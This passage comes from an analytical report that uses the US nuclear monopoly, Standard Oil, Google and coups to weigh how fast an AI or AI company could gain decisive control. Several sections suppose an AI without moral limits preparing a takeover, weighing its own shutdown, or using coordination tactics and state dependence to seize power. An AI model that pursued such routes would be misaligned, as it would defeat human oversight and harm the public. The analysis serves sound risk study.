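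The earlier wars fit Biddle's argument fairly well. The Khalifa's uncoordinated charges gave Kitchener's guns ideal targets. *Imperialism and War Technology* describes the habit of attacking as a major cause of African and Asian defeats, though it notes that some guerrilla fighters were remarkably hard to subdue. France had a better rifle than its enemy in 1870 and more tanks in 1940, but lost both times. Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's later book *Military Power*, says this emphasis on "force employment", meaning how an army uses what it has, challenges explanations based on technology and numbers. An AI that combined better weapons with better judgement might therefore gain a larger advantage than it would from either alone, but mainly over opponents who made mistakes.

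### How quickly rivals copied innovations

Biddle was partly arguing against the belief that the Gulf War had begun a "revolution in military affairs". Historians have long had a similar debate about the early modern "military revolution", the theory that Sharman rejects as an explanation of Europe's first overseas empires. In 1955 Michael Roberts dated this revolution to between about 1560 and 1660 and stressed new infantry tactics and larger armies. Geoffrey Parker later gave more weight to artillery and new fortresses, and extended the period to three centuries. Critics such as Jeremy Black doubt that a change this slow was a revolution. If the change did take a century or more, European states had time to learn from each other, which helps explain why none conquered the continent.

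In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how fast such innovations spread depends on how much they cost and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use them. The *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies explains that adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few states adopt the innovation first, many follow in quick succession, and the rate then levels off.

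Rich states can soon adopt an innovation that is expensive but fits existing habits, and so keep their lead. When an innovation requires a new kind of organisation, the leading states may fall behind because they have the most invested in the old one. Horowitz's examples include aircraft carriers, which required both money and new skills, so few navies ever used them well. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not fit the way they worked.

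Copying times have varied widely:

| Innovation | Early adopter | Later adopter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal conscription without paid substitutes | Prussia, 1814 | France, 1872 | 58 years |
| Breech-loading rifle as a standard infantry weapon | Prussia, 1841 | France, 1866 | 25 years |
| Battleship armed mainly with large guns | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Armoured division | Germany, 1935 | United States, 1940 | 5 years |
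| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years |

Horowitz's theory explains some of these differences. Conscription forced France to change how its army worked and to end the right of richer families to buy their sons out of service. Germany already had large shipyards and a battle fleet, so it could answer Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, mainly by spending money, though it did not finish widening the Kiel Canal for the larger ships until 1914. Stealth aircraft required materials, design methods and manufacturing skills that rivals could not simply buy. The Soviet Union, by comparison, matched the American atomic bomb in only four years.

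During part of the longest gaps, rivals saw little reason to copy. France had known about the needle gun long before 1866, but adopted the Chassepot within two months of Königgrätz and had about a million by 1870. It passed its conscription law the year after its defeat by Prussia. The United States created its armoured force in July 1940, less than three weeks after France signed the armistice. A frontrunner may therefore have a long lead while others doubt that its innovation matters, then lose much of that lead within a few years of showing that it does. Competing AI developers already watch each other closely, so they would probably not ignore a major advance for that long.

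Some states also tried to prevent copying. Headrick found that Europeans were careful to keep their newest guns away from Africans and Asians. In the Brussels Act of 1890, European governments agreed to restrict the sale of modern firearms in much of Africa, and the 1899 agreement that set up Sudan's new government called for the Act to be enforced. Samori Touré, a West African ruler, bought breech-loading rifles anyway and had blacksmiths copy them, though they could not match the output of European factories. He fought the French, with interruptions, from 1882 until they captured him in 1898.

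The other European powers caught up with Prussia. Austria, France and Russia adopted universal conscription between 1868 and 1874, and by 1914 each had a general staff and detailed railway timetables for war. Germany then tried to defeat France in about six weeks before turning against Russia, but its advance failed near Paris in September 1914 and the war lasted more than four years. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* attributes the German plan to overconfidence in the country's railways and industry, and warns that a partial advantage in AI could tempt leaders into the same mistake.

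## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. According to the Carnegie Council (2010), the Soviet bomb was roughly as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and its timing profoundly shocked the West. For just over four years, the United States alone had the most destructive weapon yet built. It did not gain control of the world in that time, or even stop its main rival from dominating eastern Europe and building a bomb.

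Writers on AI disagree about whether the United States had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, or never had one. If it did have one, an AI with a similar lead and fewer scruples might have taken control. If it didn't, such an AI would have met the same obstacles as the Americans.

### How many bombs the United States had

The government kept the size of the stockpile secret for decades. Energy secretary Hazel O'Leary released the early figures in 1993, according to *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The table below shows those figures, taken from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*, beside a higher series that Gartner compiled in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

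| Year | Official stockpile | Total yield, megatons | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 549 |

According to official figures, the average bomb of the monopoly years had the explosive force of 20,000 to 25,000 tons of TNT. One hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 released more than three times the energy of the whole 1949 stockpile.

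Abrahamson (2002), in *The Sandia Pioneers*, reports a contemporary estimate that defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs. By either count, the stockpile did not reach that number until 1951, two years after the Soviet test. Making the enriched uranium and plutonium was the slow part. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that separating uranium took about 60% of the wartime project's budget. After the war many of the scientists went home, and for a time technical problems threatened to close at least part of the plutonium plant.

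Few people in the government knew any of this. President Harry Truman learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, and someone in the room recalled that he "looked grim and gray". Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, complained in a 1949 speech that only a small circle knew whether the United States had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (quoted in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

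### Getting the bombs to their targets

Nobody could keep the early bombs ready for use. The plutonium core gave off enough heat to soften the explosives around it within hours, so crews had to insert it at a late stage. The batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days. The army began training its own assembly teams only in the second half of 1946. In an eleven-day field exercise in November 1947, these teams flew the parts of six bombs and a portable building from New Mexico to Utah by a roundabout route, finished the bombs there and handed them to bomber crews.

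In *Tempting Fate* (2019), the political scientist Paul Avey studies why countries without nuclear weapons confront countries that have them. Avey writes that in 1948 a crew of 39 still needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and that all the teams together could prepare two a day. At that rate, preparing the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days.

Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 aircraft that could carry atomic bombs. All were B-29s, which could not reach Soviet targets from American soil and return, so they needed bases abroad. They also lacked fighter escorts and detailed information about their targets. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit the target. In 303 practice runs, about half the bombs would have missed by almost two miles or more, too far for a Hiroshima-sized explosion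 to destroy their targets.

### Soviet strength in Europe

Meanwhile the rest of the American armed forces shrank. Within five months of Japan's surrender, the army fell from eight million men to about four million, and the navy lost more than half its people. By 1948 the main American combat forces in Germany were two divisions. The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, 30 to 35 of them in eastern Europe, and American planners thought it could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising.

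A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some of these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but Avey thinks the West still could not have defended the continent. Under American war plans, Allied troops would retreat at first while bombers attacked Soviet industry with atomic weapons. The planners did not expect the bombing to win the war, so the United States would then have had to raise a large army and retake Europe, much as it had in the Second World War.

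Pimpale counts an advantage as decisive only if it can defeat retaliation. Soviet bombers could do little harm to the United States, but the Red Army could have responded to a nuclear attack by occupying the countries the Americans most wanted to protect.

The monopoly seems to have made Stalin more careful. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan when Truman refused it, and he withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946. In June 1948 he challenged the United States directly by blocking the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans and British supplied the city by air, and after nearly a year he gave way rather than escalate. Avey attributes this restraint partly to fear of the bomb, but concedes there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed it during the blockade. Even if Avey is right, the bomb only limited how far Stalin would go and did not give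 Truman control over the territory Stalin already held.

### The Baruch Plan and preventive war

The United States could have tried to make its monopoly permanent by agreement or by force. It tried agreement in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. The great powers would also lose their veto over penalties for breaking the rules. As Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence*, Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Accepting it would also have required him to stop a bomb programme he had made urgent after Hiroshima.

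The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union first. He expected the Soviets to get the bomb soon, with the help of their spies, and thought that a far worse war would then be inevitable. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued for a time that the United States should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of the bomb.

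After defeating or intimidating the Soviet Union, the United States would have had to spend decades inspecting mines, factories and laboratories there and in every other country that might build a bomb, including allies such as Britain, which tested one in 1952. A nuclear strike might have taken days or weeks, but the United States had neither the troops nor the inspectors for the much longer work of making its monopoly permanent.

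### Whether the advantage was decisive

In the forum post *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Paul Christiano describes the bomb as probably the best example of a sudden technological jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical ones, with nothing in between, so engineers could not start with a weak version and improve it gradually.

Christiano thinks the bomb's military effect was less abrupt than the advance in physics behind it. By his estimate, a wartime atomic bomb cost about as much to manufacture as conventional explosives of the same power. Even with development costs included, the bombs of 1945 cost about as much per death as firebombing, and by 1950 atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much. On this view, the United States took four years to build the weapon and another four to make it much better than its existing weapons. He tentatively concluded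 that a four-year lead would be decisive and a two-year lead probably would not.

His readers objected from several directions:

- The B-29 was slow, and Soviet jet fighters might have stopped most or even all of the bombers.
- Soviet nuclear sites were secret and scattered, and the Americans could not use every bomb at once without disarming themselves.
- Nobody in Washington knew that the lead would last four years. Some planners expected ten or twenty.
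- A four-year lead in tanks, fighters or codebreaking would also have decided the Second World War, so the bomb was less exceptional than it looks.
- Cost per ton of TNT is the wrong measure. What mattered was the time needed to destroy each target, and one aircraft could now do to a city what had previously taken a whole bombing campaign.

A participant in Grace's reading group added that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered. Losing a few more cities might only have led Stalin to occupy the rest of Europe.

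The best reply to most of these points is that the stockpile was small because the United States had no plan to use it for conquest. A government that wanted world control in 1945 would have kept its army together, continued wartime production, maintained its bombs and trained its crews. It might then have needed to destroy only an opponent's capital and main centres of war production to force a surrender. It could also have expanded the bomb project, which by Ord's figures employed only about one American in a thousand at its wartime peak. But a bigger budget could not have produced hundreds of bombs in 1946, because the reactors and separation plants took years to build.

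The United States therefore probably had no decisive advantage in the first two or three years. By 1949 it might have been able to win a long and terrible war, though its planners doubted that bombing alone would win it, and victory would still have left it far from governing the world. Bostrom suggests only that American forces might have held a decisive lead, or been able to build one, during the monopoly and for a while afterwards.

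The United States also built most of the bombs in the last two years of its monopoly, when the official stockpile grew from 13 to 170. Its arsenal was therefore at its largest up to then when the monopoly ended. It was still far ahead in 1951, when it had 438 bombs and the Soviet Union, by the usual estimate, had about 25.

If the monopoly had lasted slightly longer, the United States would have had far more bombs before it ended. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) cites an estimate that the Soviet Union would have needed an extra year or two without its spies. The head of the Soviet programme said that uranium captured in Germany saved about another year. If the two delays had added up, the first Soviet test might have come in 1952, when the United States had 841 bombs, about five times as many as in 1949. The length of a lead is a poor guide to its value when the leader's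 production is growing this fast.

One of Christiano's readers argued that the comparison with AI fails because a new bomb took years to mass-produce, while anyone with enough computers can copy a finished program at once. An AI developer's lead could therefore be worth more on its first day than the American lead was in its first two years. Another reader replied that an AI would still have to move physical things to do serious harm, and could face delays like those of 1946 in doing so.

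### Why the United States held back

Bostrom gives several reasons why a human group with a decisive advantage might not use it. Governments usually dislike large gambles, and few would stake all their territory on a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. People also follow moral rules that forbid some actions whatever the benefit, and they hesitate to do something irreversible when they can't foresee the result.

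Internal disagreement is another restraint. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the rest, 35 of the 60 might then turn on the other 25, and the winners could split again. Each member therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. The costs of conquest are a further restraint. Bostrom calls the costs of a nuclear war for world control "almost unthinkably large", even with a monopoly.

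An AI might lack these restraints. It could value each additional resource as much as the last, which would make a risky attempt to take everything more attractive. It might have no moral limits, it might predict the outcome better, and if it were a single unified agent, it would have no internal factions to fear. Superior technology could also make conquest possible with little effort or harm. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

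Truman's record supports the claim that restraint mattered. He kept the weapons in civilian hands, and he told his defence secretary in 1948 that he prayed he would never have to use them again but would do so if necessary. He was apparently willing to use the bomb in a war someone else started, but not to start one. The interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* also credits ethical, political and normative limits.

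But we can't tell from this case how much difference these limits made, because a government with no scruples would also have had good reason to wait. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, so an attack that year would probably have failed to disarm the Soviet Union, and the Americans might have lost western Europe. The United States never tried to use its monopoly to create a world government, so the absence of one is weak evidence about whether it could have succeeded.

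Willingness also affected capability. The United States had few bombs and a shrinking army partly because its voters wanted the soldiers home and many of its officials hoped for international control. An AI that intended from the start to take over would presumably use its lead to prepare. This strengthens Bostrom's argument, since the American example may understate what a determined actor could have done in the same four years.

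His argument is weaker for an AI that people still control. If a government has to give the order, its leaders' fears, rivalries and moral limits affect the decision. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a first strike against a nuclear power would require those leaders to bet that an untested AI system would work perfectly. An AI acting for itself might also be cautious if a failed attempt would lead people to shut it down.

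Human leaders might also show less restraint if their lead were much larger. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes a scenario in which the United States acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would then have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviet Union could protect its weapons. In reality, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to keep some means of retaliation. If AI gave one government several years of military progress in a few months, its rivals might not have time to preserve theirs.

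## Companies that came to dominate their markets

Standard Oil refined about 4% of American oil in 1870 and about 90% by the end of that decade. Google, founded in 1998, took ten years to reach 60% of American web searches. Neither company had an army or was trying to govern a country. Their histories are relevant to AI because companies own the most capable AI systems, so an AI takeover could begin with commercial success.

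### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller first invested in a Cleveland oil refinery in 1862, when refiners mainly made kerosene for lamps. Montague (1904) writes in *The Rise and Progress of the Standard Oil Company* that an efficient refinery soon needed about $500,000 of capital, so small firms had to grow or combine. Rockefeller combined several firms in 1867 and incorporated the business as the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870.

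In February and March 1872, John D. Rockefeller bought 22 of his 26 Cleveland competitors in less than six weeks, according to PBS's *The Cleveland Massacre*. Both the count and the dates are disputed. The government later charged that Standard Oil had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 to 40 refineries. Standard replied that it had made or begun negotiating some of the purchases in late 1871. The Cleveland refineries gave Rockefeller about a third of the country's refining business, according to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil*. He then bought out refiners in Pittsburgh, Philadelphia, Baltimore and New York.

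| Date | Event | Standard's share of American refining |
|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Incorporation in Ohio | 4% of output, or 10% of capacity |
| 1872 | Cleveland purchases | About a third |
| 1880 | Control of the main refining centres | 90–95% |
| 1904 | Year covered by a federal investigation | Over 84% |
| 1911 | Court-ordered break-up | Under 70% |

The 4% figure is Montague's, and the final figure comes from the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*. *The Antitrust Curse of Bigness* (Orbach and Campbell Rebling, 2012) gives the figures for capacity in 1870 and for 1880 and 1904.

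### Rebates, efficiency and acquisition

Railways at the time often charged large customers less than the published rate by refunding part of the payment as a rebate. In late 1871 Tom Scott of the Pennsylvania Railroad launched a more ambitious scheme, in which three competing railways would raise their oil rates and sign a contract with a group of large refiners called the South Improvement Company. The refiners would send 45% of their oil by the Pennsylvania and split the rest equally between the Erie and the New York Central, so that no railway gained by cutting its prices. In return, the railways would pay the refiners rebates on their own oil and "drawbacks", which were payments on the oil their competitors shipped. The railways would also give the refiners records of every barrel those competitors shipped.

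*Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?* (Crane 2012) gives an example with a published rate of $2 a barrel. A member of the group would pay $1.50 after a 50-cent rebate. An outsider would pay the full $2, and 50 cents of that would go to the member.

The South Improvement Company never carried any oil. Producers boycotted the refiners involved, and Pennsylvania's legislature repealed the company's charter in April 1872. By then Rockefeller had used the threat of the scheme to buy out neighbouring refiners.

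Defenders of Standard argue that it earned its rebates by saving the railways money. It took over loading, supplied its own tank cars and accepted the risk of fire. Lake Shore Railroad executives said that sixty carloads a day would let them run whole trains of oil, cutting the round trip between Cleveland and New York from thirty days to ten. At that speed, they could have carried the traffic with $300,000 of equipment instead of $900,000. But Standard did not have sixty carloads of its own and had to pool shipments with other Cleveland refiners. Crane concludes that the savings justified part of the rebates, but sees no evidence that the rebates were in proportion to the savings.

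*Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (Granitz and Klein, 1996) offers another explanation, that Standard Oil came to dominate refining by enforcing a cartel among the railways. Railways were much harder to build than refineries, so a cartel was profitable in transport rather than in refining. Standard enforced the cartel by moving its shipments from one railway to another whenever their shares drifted from the agreed levels. In return, the railways helped it buy other refiners and kept new ones out. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) largely accepts this account, and adds that Standard's refineries were bigger than efficient production required. *Rethinking the Economic Basis of the Standard Oil Refining Monopoly* (Priest, 2012) considers the company's success still poorly understood.

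The speed of the Cleveland purchases supports Granitz and Klein's explanation. Standard can't have become much more efficient in six weeks, but its competitors' expectations about freight rates could change that quickly. Efficiency may explain why Standard was large enough in 1871 for the railways to want it as a partner. Its growth then sped up mainly because it bought working refineries instead of having to build its own.

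Historians also disagree about whether Standard sold oil below cost to ruin competitors. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, searched the trial record and found no case in which the tactic had worked. Leslie (2012), in *Revisiting the Revisionist History of Standard Oil*, replies that McGee never compared Standard's prices with its costs, and sometimes dismissed a witness only because a Standard employee had contradicted them. Leslie also says that the Supreme Court found Standard guilty of the practice, but the passage he quotes is the Court's summary of the government's charges. Most of the evidence concerns local sales after Standard already dominated refining, so price cutting probably had little to do with its rise in the 1870s.

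### Google's rise in web search

Google entered a market that already had several search engines. The research firm comScore estimated Google's share of American searches at 37% in July 2005, 44% in 2006, 55% in 2007, 62% in 2008 and 65% in 2009. Other counts put its share at about 80% by 2009. According to iClarified's *Judge Rules Google Illegally Monopolized Search Market* (2024), by 2020 Google had 89.2% of all searches and 94.9% of mobile searches, compared with 5.5% and 1.3% for Microsoft's Bing.

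Google began with a better way of ranking web pages, which used the links between them as evidence of their quality. Its search engine then improved as more people used it, a kind of network effect. Users' clicks help Google rank results for later searches, especially for rare queries. More users also attract more advertisers, whose money pays for further improvements.

Google also paid Apple and other companies to make it the default search engine, spending about $26 billion on this in 2021. Bing's entire revenue in 2022 was $12 billion, according to JD Supra, so Microsoft would have struggled to outbid Google from Bing's revenue alone.

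In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally kept its monopoly through exclusive contracts with browser developers, device makers and wireless carriers (the Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024)). A critic quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* objects that people simply prefer Google. Google has 80% of searches even on Windows devices, where Microsoft makes Bing the default.

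That figure shows that many people will go to some trouble to use Google. But in Edge, the Microsoft browser that comes with Windows, about 80% of searches go to Bing, so the default clearly affects people who don't install another browser. Quality seems to have mattered more at first, since Google's share grew fastest when most Americans used Internet Explorer, whose default was Microsoft's own search engine. Default payments better explain how Google kept its position when searching moved to phones.

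### What slowed the companies down

Rockefeller needed money to buy competitors. Standard raised its capital from $1 million to $2.5 million on 1 January 1872, the day before the South Improvement Company finished organising, according to Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of the company (reproduced by PageTutor). Pipelines cost even more, which Montague says is why Standard did not organise them into a system until the mid-1870s.

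Standard Oil hardly had to wait for customers. They already burned kerosene, and a household in Ohio could keep buying it from the same shop after Standard bought the refinery. Google could not buy users this way, at least until it began paying to be the default search engine. Each person had to hear of Google and decide to switch. Switching was free and took seconds, but it still took years to spread through the population.

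Standard Oil and Google were hard to imitate directly. Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Bing and remained far behind Google. New resources and technologies did more to weaken the two leaders. Standard had never owned much of the country's crude oil, and after 1901 companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew around new fields in Texas. As a result, Standard had lost a quarter of its share before the courts broke it up. Google's search engine now competes with AI chatbots, which answer many of the same questions.

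The law moved much more slowly than either company. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard of Ohio to leave the trust through which nine trustees ran some forty companies. The trustees complied on paper, and by 1899 they had reorganised the business under a New Jersey company that held the same shares. Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal law against monopolies, in 1890, but the government did not use it to sue for Standard's dissolution until November 1906. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911, about thirty years after Standard had reached 90% of the market.

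The American government sued Google on 20 October 2020, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, and waited almost four years for a ruling. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta barred exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He gave competition from AI as one reason for caution. Google appealed. A company whose advantage grew over months could be far stronger by the end of such a case than at the start.

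### Why market dominance is not decisive control

Standard Oil tried to turn its wealth into political power. Lamoreaux records that it gave $250,000 to the campaign against William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate for president in 1896. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the company. Marcus Hanna, a powerful figure in Watson's own party, warned him that the case was a great mistake for someone hoping for promotion, but Watson carried on and won.

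Standard Oil had no way to refuse the final judgment of 1911. It owned its refineries and pipelines through shares, contracts and property titles, which had value only because courts and police enforced them. Once the judges had declared the New Jersey company's control of its subsidiaries illegal, the subsidiaries' managers had no reason to obey it. The order split the business into 34 companies, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). The East India Company could resist local rulers because it had its own soldiers and tax revenue, but few companies since have had either.

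Being indispensable did give Standard some protection. The lower court had given it thirty days to dissolve and banned it from trading between states until it did. The U.S. Supreme Court lifted the ban, because a sudden halt in oil supplies could seriously harm the public, and extended the deadline to at least six months. Standard's shareholders also kept their stakes, now divided among the new companies. A government can therefore take control away from a dominant company fairly easily if it keeps the company's services running and leaves its owners rich, but shutting the company down would be much harder.

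The same limits apply to today's largest companies. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* observes that no company has revenue equal to even 1% of world output. Walmart, which it lists as the largest by revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, or 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion output. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because most of its revenue pays for goods that other companies made, while world output counts only the value each company adds.

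### The present gap between AI companies

No AI company has a position like Standard Oil's in 1880. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of roughly similar strength. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

Earlier leads were also short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors needed about a year to match it. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. These are gaps between released models, but companies also use models they have not released, so the leader's real advantage could be larger or smaller.

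AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, but no single company has come to dominate the market. OpenAI's revenue rose from under $4 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025 and kept growing in 2026. Anthropic's grew faster in 2025, from a smaller base. Both have spent more than they earned, so they have depended on investors to pay for their next models.

AI developers need far more capital than Rockefeller did. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4 cost $480 million. Such costs keep out most newcomers, but several rich companies still compete. Many business customers can switch models by changing a few lines of code, so a better model can gain customers quickly and lose them as quickly when a competitor catches up. Default placement in phones and office software could make switching less common, as it did in search.

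### From a product lead to political power

An AI company would need revenue of more than $1.1 trillion a year to reach 1% of world output. A company with $50 billion in revenue would get there in just under three years if it tripled its revenue every year. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends around $50 trillion a year on human labour, so an AI that could replace most workers would have a large enough market. Past growth is a poor guide to whether any company could keep up that pace, and high revenue would still not give a company control over a government.

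The company's lead would also have to last, which requires either secrecy or a feedback loop in which AI improves AI faster than competitors can follow. And the company would have to need fewer people. Amazon has about 1.5 million workers, and any large company that defied the law today would depend on thousands of employees who could refuse, resign or call the police. If AI systems did nearly all the work, a few executives could act without having to persuade their employees.

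The state would have to become dependent as well. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which AI companies provide most of a government's tax revenue, draft its policies and run much of its military equipment. Officials could then need a company's own systems to restrain it. In one invented scenario, the American government responds to competition with China by merging all AI development into a single project. The leading company takes three of the nine seats on the project's governing council and supplies the AI that advises the other members. Six years after the company's first breakthrough, its executives and those of its closest competitor could seize control openly, but do not need to.

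The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has raised the possibility that a company could also outgrow everyone else and eventually become able to overpower nations. According to 80,000 Hours, a company or country attempting this would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, keep its technology from spreading, and trust that no faction inside it would later use the same method against the rest. A company with less than 1% of world output is far from meeting the first condition, so political influence seems the more plausible route.

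That route depends on governments failing to act while they still can. Standard's critics could see what it was doing, and a state legislature cancelled the South Improvement Company's charter within about three months of its contracts with the railways. The courts took decades to deal with the monopoly that followed, but they could still act because Standard never acquired the means to disobey them.

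## Coups, in which control changes hands within hours

Standard Oil had to obey the courts because it had no armed force of its own. Officers who lead a coup usually command soldiers already, and some have taken over a country in less than a day. Coups are the main exception to the slow pace of conquest and therefore the best historical support for the idea that a takeover could be fast.

### How often coups succeed

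In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the chief executive. This definition excludes rebellions, foreign invasions, mass protests and plots that nobody acted on. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

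Other researchers use slightly different rules. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), also sets the limit at a week but requires the new government to be substantively different, according to a passage quoted by Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, require ten days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* also counts leaders who illegally extend their own power. All four find that about half of attempts succeed:

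| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 (49.7%) |
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 (50.5%) |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 (48.0%) |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 (53.6%) |

Plotters risk prison or death, so, as *Coups and regimes* points out, they rarely act without some assurance of success. These figures therefore don't mean that a group of officers picked at random would have an even chance. The lists give each coup's date but not its length in hours, so they can't show how long a seizure takes on average.

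### Why officers change sides

Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they joined in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers from fighting other soldiers. Singh rejects the common views of a coup as a small battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a violent election, which the more popular side wins.

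Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Suppose that two commanders must each back the plotters or the government. Commander A prefers the plotters and commander B prefers the government, but both would rather be on the same side than fight each other. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A and the second is its value to B:

| | B backs the plotters | B backs the government |
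|---|---|---|
| A backs the plotters | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A backs the government | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

When both commanders are on the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so either side can win. If *p* is the probability that A backs the plotters, B's expected payoff is 2*p* from joining them and 3(1 − *p*) from staying loyal. B therefore does better by joining whenever *p* is above 60%, even though B would prefer the coup to fail.

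Plotters therefore try to make their success appear settled, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of *Seizing Power*. They seize the main broadcasters and announce that they have won. A broadcast works better than private messages because every officer who hears it knows the others have heard it too. If enough of them believe the announcement, they join the plotters and make it true. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says the strongest plotters win quickly and with little bloodshed, while weaker ones have to use more force.

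### Portugal, 25 April 1974

The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 were mostly captains and majors tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa. At 12.20 a.m. on 25 April a radio station played the song "Grândola, Vila Morena", their signal for units to move. Within about four hours they had taken the main broadcasters in Lisbon. At 4.26 a.m. they read their first statement, which asked people to stay at home and the police not to resist.

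Captain Fernando Salgueiro Maia reached the ministries beside the river at about 6 a.m. with some 240 men. The government sent tanks against him, but the crews refused a brigadier's order to fire. By early afternoon Maia's men had surrounded the barracks where the prime minister, Marcelo Caetano, had taken refuge. Caetano surrendered at about 6 p.m., less than eighteen hours after the song. The only deaths came when the secret police fired on a crowd, killing four people.

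The tank crews behaved as Singh's theory predicts, but many soldiers also wanted the wars to end, so the coup partly resembled an election. Only the seizure of power was fast. The officers had been organising for about seven months, and one regiment had already marched too early and failed. Afterwards the winners struggled with each other for control of the state until November 1975.

### The Soviet Union, August 1991

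The Soviet plotters started from a much stronger position. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence and interior ministers, and Vladimir Kryuchkov, head of the KGB security service. They wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty on 20 August that would give the Soviet republics more power. Kryuchkov also knew from a bugged conversation on 29 July that Gorbachev planned to dismiss several of them.

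| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 August, 4.30 p.m. | KGB officers cut the telephone lines at Gorbachev's holiday house in Crimea. He refuses to cooperate, and they confine him there. |
| 19 August, 4.20 a.m. | Kryuchkov sends 60 commandos to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, then calls them off. |
| 5.57 a.m. | The plotters announce a state of emergency on the radio. |
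| 9 a.m. | Tanks approach the Russian parliament. |
| 12.50 p.m. | Yeltsin, standing on a tank outside, calls the takeover illegal. |
| 6 p.m. | The plotters hold a press conference. The hands of the acting president, Gennady Yanayev, shake. |
| 9 p.m. | Some tank crews side with Yeltsin. |
| 21 August, soon after midnight | Three civilians die in a clash with troops near the parliament. |
| 1.15 p.m. | The plotters leave Moscow. |
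| 5.10 p.m. | The Soviet parliament restores Gorbachev to power. |

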